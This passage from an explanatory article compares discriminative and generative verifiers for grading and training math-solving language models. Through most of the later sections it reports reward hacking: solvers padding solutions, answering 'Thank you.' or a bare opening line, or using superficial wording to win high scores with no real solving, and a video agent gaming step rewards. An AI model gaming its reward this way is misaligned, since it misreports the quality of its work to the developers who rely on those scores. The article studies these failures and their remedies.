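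The team trained Qwen3-4B as a generative verifier on the English sentences and labels alone. On 200 new proofs, it labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels and 48.2% for the model without further training. On human-graded IMO-level proofs, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the PRM800K version and 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

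The gain in selection was small. When choosing among 16 IMO-level proofs, the verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labeled with each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in both cases. Since most PRM800K solutions aren't proofs, the improvement may come from training on proofs as much as from Lean's labels.

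A proof written in Lean doesn't need a learned verifier to check its steps because, as Shao and colleagues note, a formal proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. Formal provers are also catching up with systems that write proofs in English. Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2.

A person or model that understands the original problem still has to check that the formal statement matches it. Suppose the problem is about whole numbers $n > 1$, but the translator declares $n$ to be positive and then types $n < 1$. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a very short proof of almost any claim about it. The proof is valid but irrelevant to the original problem. Checking the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

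## Which kind holds up when a solver is trained on its scores?

Neither kind has held up reliably. Solvers have learned to get top scores from Qwen's PRM-7B without solving anything, and one solver exploited a generative verifier that had done well in ordinary tests. The closest thing to a direct comparison favors the discriminative verifier, but the verifiers in that comparison only had to check a final answer against a known one.

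### From choosing solutions to shaping them

Best-of-N leaves the solver as it is, so a verifier's mistake costs at most one answer. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's scores change the solver. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the solver write a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

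The update makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, and it uses no other information about solution quality.

Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains an empty phrase that the verifier wrongly scores as perfect. With best-of-8, the phrase can affect the choice of solution on only 0.8% of problems. But suppose the solver is trained on the scores, and each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1. After 100 updates, the phrase appears in 93% of the solver's solutions.

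Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains it as a change of distribution. A verifier can predict the labels well on the solutions collected for its training and still be wrong about the ones the solver later learns to write. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that the verifier has to extrapolate more as the solver moves further from the verifier's training data. A good score on ProcessBench therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will work as a reward.

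### Why summing step scores pays for padding

Training a solver, like ranking solutions, requires the developer to choose how to combine a process model's step scores. Reinforcement learning traditionally maximizes the sum of all rewards. The table shows this sum for some invented solutions to the octagon problem, in which a harmless sentence such as "An octagon has eight corners" scores 0.98.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
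|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 2.75 | 0.90 |
| Right, with five harmless sentences added | the same, and five of 0.98 | 7.65 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with five harmless sentences added | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, and five of 0.98 | 6.95 | 0.20 |
| One harmless sentence and nothing else | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Padding nearly triples the correct solution's reward when the scores are summed, and a padded wrong solution gets a higher reward than a concise correct one. If the reward is the minimum score instead, padding does not raise it, and the wrong solution gets a low reward.

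Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method on the minimum. Reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow from it. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the two rules for crediting step $t$ of $n$ are

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i, \qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

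Under the second rule, the worst step and every step before it share the blame, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but first multiply each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$, with $T = 0.1$. For scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90, the middle step gets 99.9% of the weight, so the sum is very close to the minimum.

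One of their training examples has three steps that plan the solution and six that carry it out, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, which taught the solver to plan without ever solving the problem. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

As the last row of the table shows, a solution that makes no mathematical claims still scores higher than a real solution under the minimum, because it has no weak step.

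### How solvers exploited process models

DeepSeek lists process models among its unsuccessful attempts and instead trained R1 with rewards from rules that check the outcome. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes DeepSeek's objections to discriminative process models: reasoning is hard to divide into steps, the models generalize poorly, solvers exploit them, and they make training inefficient.

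Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the point about exploitation. They trained a 7B process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 solvers on about 8,000 MATH problems. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

The minimum kept training stable for over 200 updates. At update 270, the process model's rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The solver had started to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Because later text doesn't affect a step's score, a polite opening can score well even if no solution follows. In every run that used only the process model, the solver ended up exploiting it.

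Their best remedy was to supply the right answers to a tenth of the problems and reward correct final answers on those. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run.

| Solver | Before training | Step scores only | Answer checks only | Step scores, with answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
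| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks on every problem, and on MATH-500, runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the updates. But taking the best version from each run hides the later collapse, and without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

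The best result, 53.3, also depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. That solver got nine more of them right than either of the solvers it was compared with, but its average lead on the other four benchmarks is only about 0.6 points. The mixed reward's lead is more convincing for the other two solvers, because it stays above two points without AMC23.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a similar test on PRM-7B itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The solver answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped there. This is a real instance of the last row of the octagon table. GRPO cannot correct it, because identical rewards within a group give the solver no learning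 signal.

A second process model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, failed in a different way. The model estimates the chance of success, and its score for the last step was the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as the solver wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and accuracy never got above 4%. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the trained solver's solutions were reworded, so about 43% of the gain came from wording.

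The setup was unusually difficult, because a 1.5B solver hardly ever gets an AIME problem right. With almost no correct solutions to reinforce, the easiest way for the solver to raise its reward was to exploit the verifier. Cheng and colleagues' solvers, by contrast, could already answer much of their training set correctly, and they improved for a long time before anything went wrong.

Models can also exploit step rewards outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence late in training and often never committed to a result. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to fade out the step reward between updates 20 and 30. This gave an average score of 0.568 across three types of task, barely better than the 0.559 from rewarding outcomes alone.

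### Do step rewards help if the marks are reliable?

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared step and outcome rewards without a learned verifier in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. A program marked a step right if its calculation matched one in the reference solution, and the step reward was the share of steps marked right. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test questions. It also shows the share of solutions with valid reasoning and how far, on average, the number of steps differed from the reference, both measured on 45 questions.

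| Reward | Right answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | Departure in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4 | not given | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3 | not given | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |

Step rewards gave ten points more accuracy than answer rewards, which is a large difference for a solver this small. The untrained model answered without writing out any reasoning, so its 33.1% isn't a fair baseline. The mix with 10% step reward did worse than no step reward. Palandye and colleagues suspect a conflict between the two goals, but variation between training runs could also explain the worse result.

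According to the paper's abstract, step rewards lead to more valid reasoning, but its figures show the reverse, with only 10 of the 45 solutions valid. Rewarding the share of correct steps still rewards padding. A three-step solution with one wrong step scores 67%, and adding three trivial but correct steps raises the score to 83%. A length penalty applied only to solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, which left some room for padding. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of valid solutions from 10 to 27.

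These results suggest that frequent feedback helps a weak solver learn. They can't show whether a process model would give the same benefit, because the solvers in the earlier experiments exploited process models' mistakes.

### Training on written verdicts

He et al. used a generative process model as a reward. They prompted a reasoning model, without training it, to judge long solutions in a way that requires as little mathematics as possible.

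If a solution ends in the right answer, the verifier looks for places where the solver noticed a mistake, often marked by words like "wait". It then finds the step that caused the mistake and judges the steps between the two. If the answer is wrong, the verifier only compares the solver's reasoning with its final write-up. It penalizes steps that made it into the write-up but not abandoned attempts, so the solver isn't discouraged from exploring. The verifier needs an answer key to sort solutions into right and wrong, so it supplements exact checking rather than replacing it.

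They also merge neighboring steps that have the same verdict into one "thought" and give each thought a single reward. In a solution with the right answer, a correct thought gets $+r$ and an incorrect one gets $-r$. After merging, correct and incorrect thoughts alternate, so their rewards add up to at most $+r$, no matter how many harmless steps the solver adds. $r$ is proportional to the solver's success rate on the problem, so the final answer counts for more on hard problems.

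He and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 6.0 points for a 1.5B solver trained on 1,800 problems, and by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, for a 7B solver trained on 1,070. Training on outcomes alone gained less, they report. The main drawback is that GPUs sit idle while the verifier generates its output. They kept all the GPUs busy by generating solutions, checking them and updating the solver at the same time, but the solver then learns from solutions generated by an earlier version of itself.

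Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of verifier more directly in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B as the solver on 3,000 problems whose answers a program can't easily check, and gave the verifiers no reference answers. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems after training with each verifier.

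| Verifier that supplied the reward | Form of verdict | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Number | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Number | 36.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Number | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Written | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Written | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Written | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to verify | Written | 43.4 |

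The best generative verifier led the best discriminative one by 7.3 points, but it was more than four times as large. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is more informative. When it judged its own solutions, it improved more than it did with any of the 7B and 8B discriminative verifiers. Size can't explain that, but the verifier's ability might, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also wrote out its reasoning and did no better than the discriminative verifiers. Two of the discriminative verifiers were general-purpose models and none was a process model, so the comparison is weak evidence about Qwen's PRMs.

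Training the verifier helped only if it learned from this solver's own solutions. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, the solver reached 41.9% with the untrained Qwen3-32B as verifier, but only 41.1% when the verifier was trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40.4% when it was trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B. A verifier used as a reward apparently needs to be trained on the kind of mistakes its solver makes. Training the 32B verifier took 128 GPUs, twice as many as training the solver.

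### When is exact answer checking not enough?

A learned verifier is unnecessary when a program can reliably match final answers to a key. But such programs reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the key gives "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more right answers from stronger solvers, which succeed on problems with more complicated answers.

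The fix was to have a small language model recheck the answers that the program rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks when trained with both, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. Training with both took 25.7% longer.

The benefit of using a large model instead of a program as the checker depends on the form of the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets. On one with mostly numerical answers, the solver's overall average reached 28.7 with a program and 30.5 with gpt-oss-120b. On the other, where the answers are equations, matrices and other complex expressions, it reached 16.3 with the program and 31.8 with gpt-oss-120b. With a fine-tuned 1.5B verifier, it fell from 13.3 before training to 9.5, so a weak learned verifier can be worse than a crude program.

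Real exam questions have simple answers less often than benchmarks suggest. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of its mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a program could check. The share was 45.4% across many subjects. A 7B solver trained on the mathematics questions reached 57.2% accuracy when a program checked its answers during training and 62.7% when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did. The 72B model also marked the test, which may have inflated the score of the solver trained on its verdicts.

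All of these verifiers compare an answer with a reference. When there is no reference, as with most new proofs, a learned verifier has to judge the reasoning itself. Even so, in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, a solver trained on hard-to-check problems with no reference answers scored 43.4%, compared with 39.6% for one trained on easy-to-check problems with a program and an answer key.

Exact checking can also reward bad solutions. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined answer checks with doubled step rewards, the solver began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

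### Is a written verdict harder to exploit?

Many researchers assume that generative verifiers hold up better when a solver is trained on their scores. Aggarwal and colleagues write that discriminative reward models are prone to exploitation because these models don't reason, but the researchers measured only how well the solver did after training, not whether it had exploited the verifier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a generative process model might catch empty replies, but leave testing this to future work.

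Huang and colleagues did measure exploitation, and they found evidence for the opposite conclusion. After they fine-tuned a 1.5B generative verifier to compare answers with the reference, it recognized 62% of the right answers that the program had missed, up from 49%. They then used it to train a solver and had GPT-4o independently mark samples of the solver's answers. After about 450 updates, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks fell, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The solver had learned to win the verifier's approval with superficial features that had no mathematical content.

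Huang and colleagues repeated the training with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. The solver's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%, with no collapse. They suggest that written reasoning gives the solver more to influence, because a misleading answer can steer the text that leads to the verdict.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two verifiers differ in size, training data and developer as well as in whether they write out their reasoning. Size is probably not the reason, since a 0.5B version of xVerify was about as hard to mislead in separate tests as the one used here. Fine-tuning may be the reason, since the same 1.5B generative model showed no sign of being exploited during solver training before it was fine-tuned. But it was already easy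 to mislead in the separate tests, and the researchers think their solver wasn't strong enough to find its weaknesses.

The result also may not carry over to verifiers that judge reasoning. PRM-7B also generates no text, yet a 1.5B solver exploited it within 100 updates. An empty reply is unlikely to pass when a verifier compares it with a reference answer, but a process model without a reference has nothing to compare it with. Settling the question would require building a discriminative and a generative verifier from the same model and data, training the same solver on each without reference answers, and tracking the solver's true accuracy. None of these studies, including those from 2026, did that.
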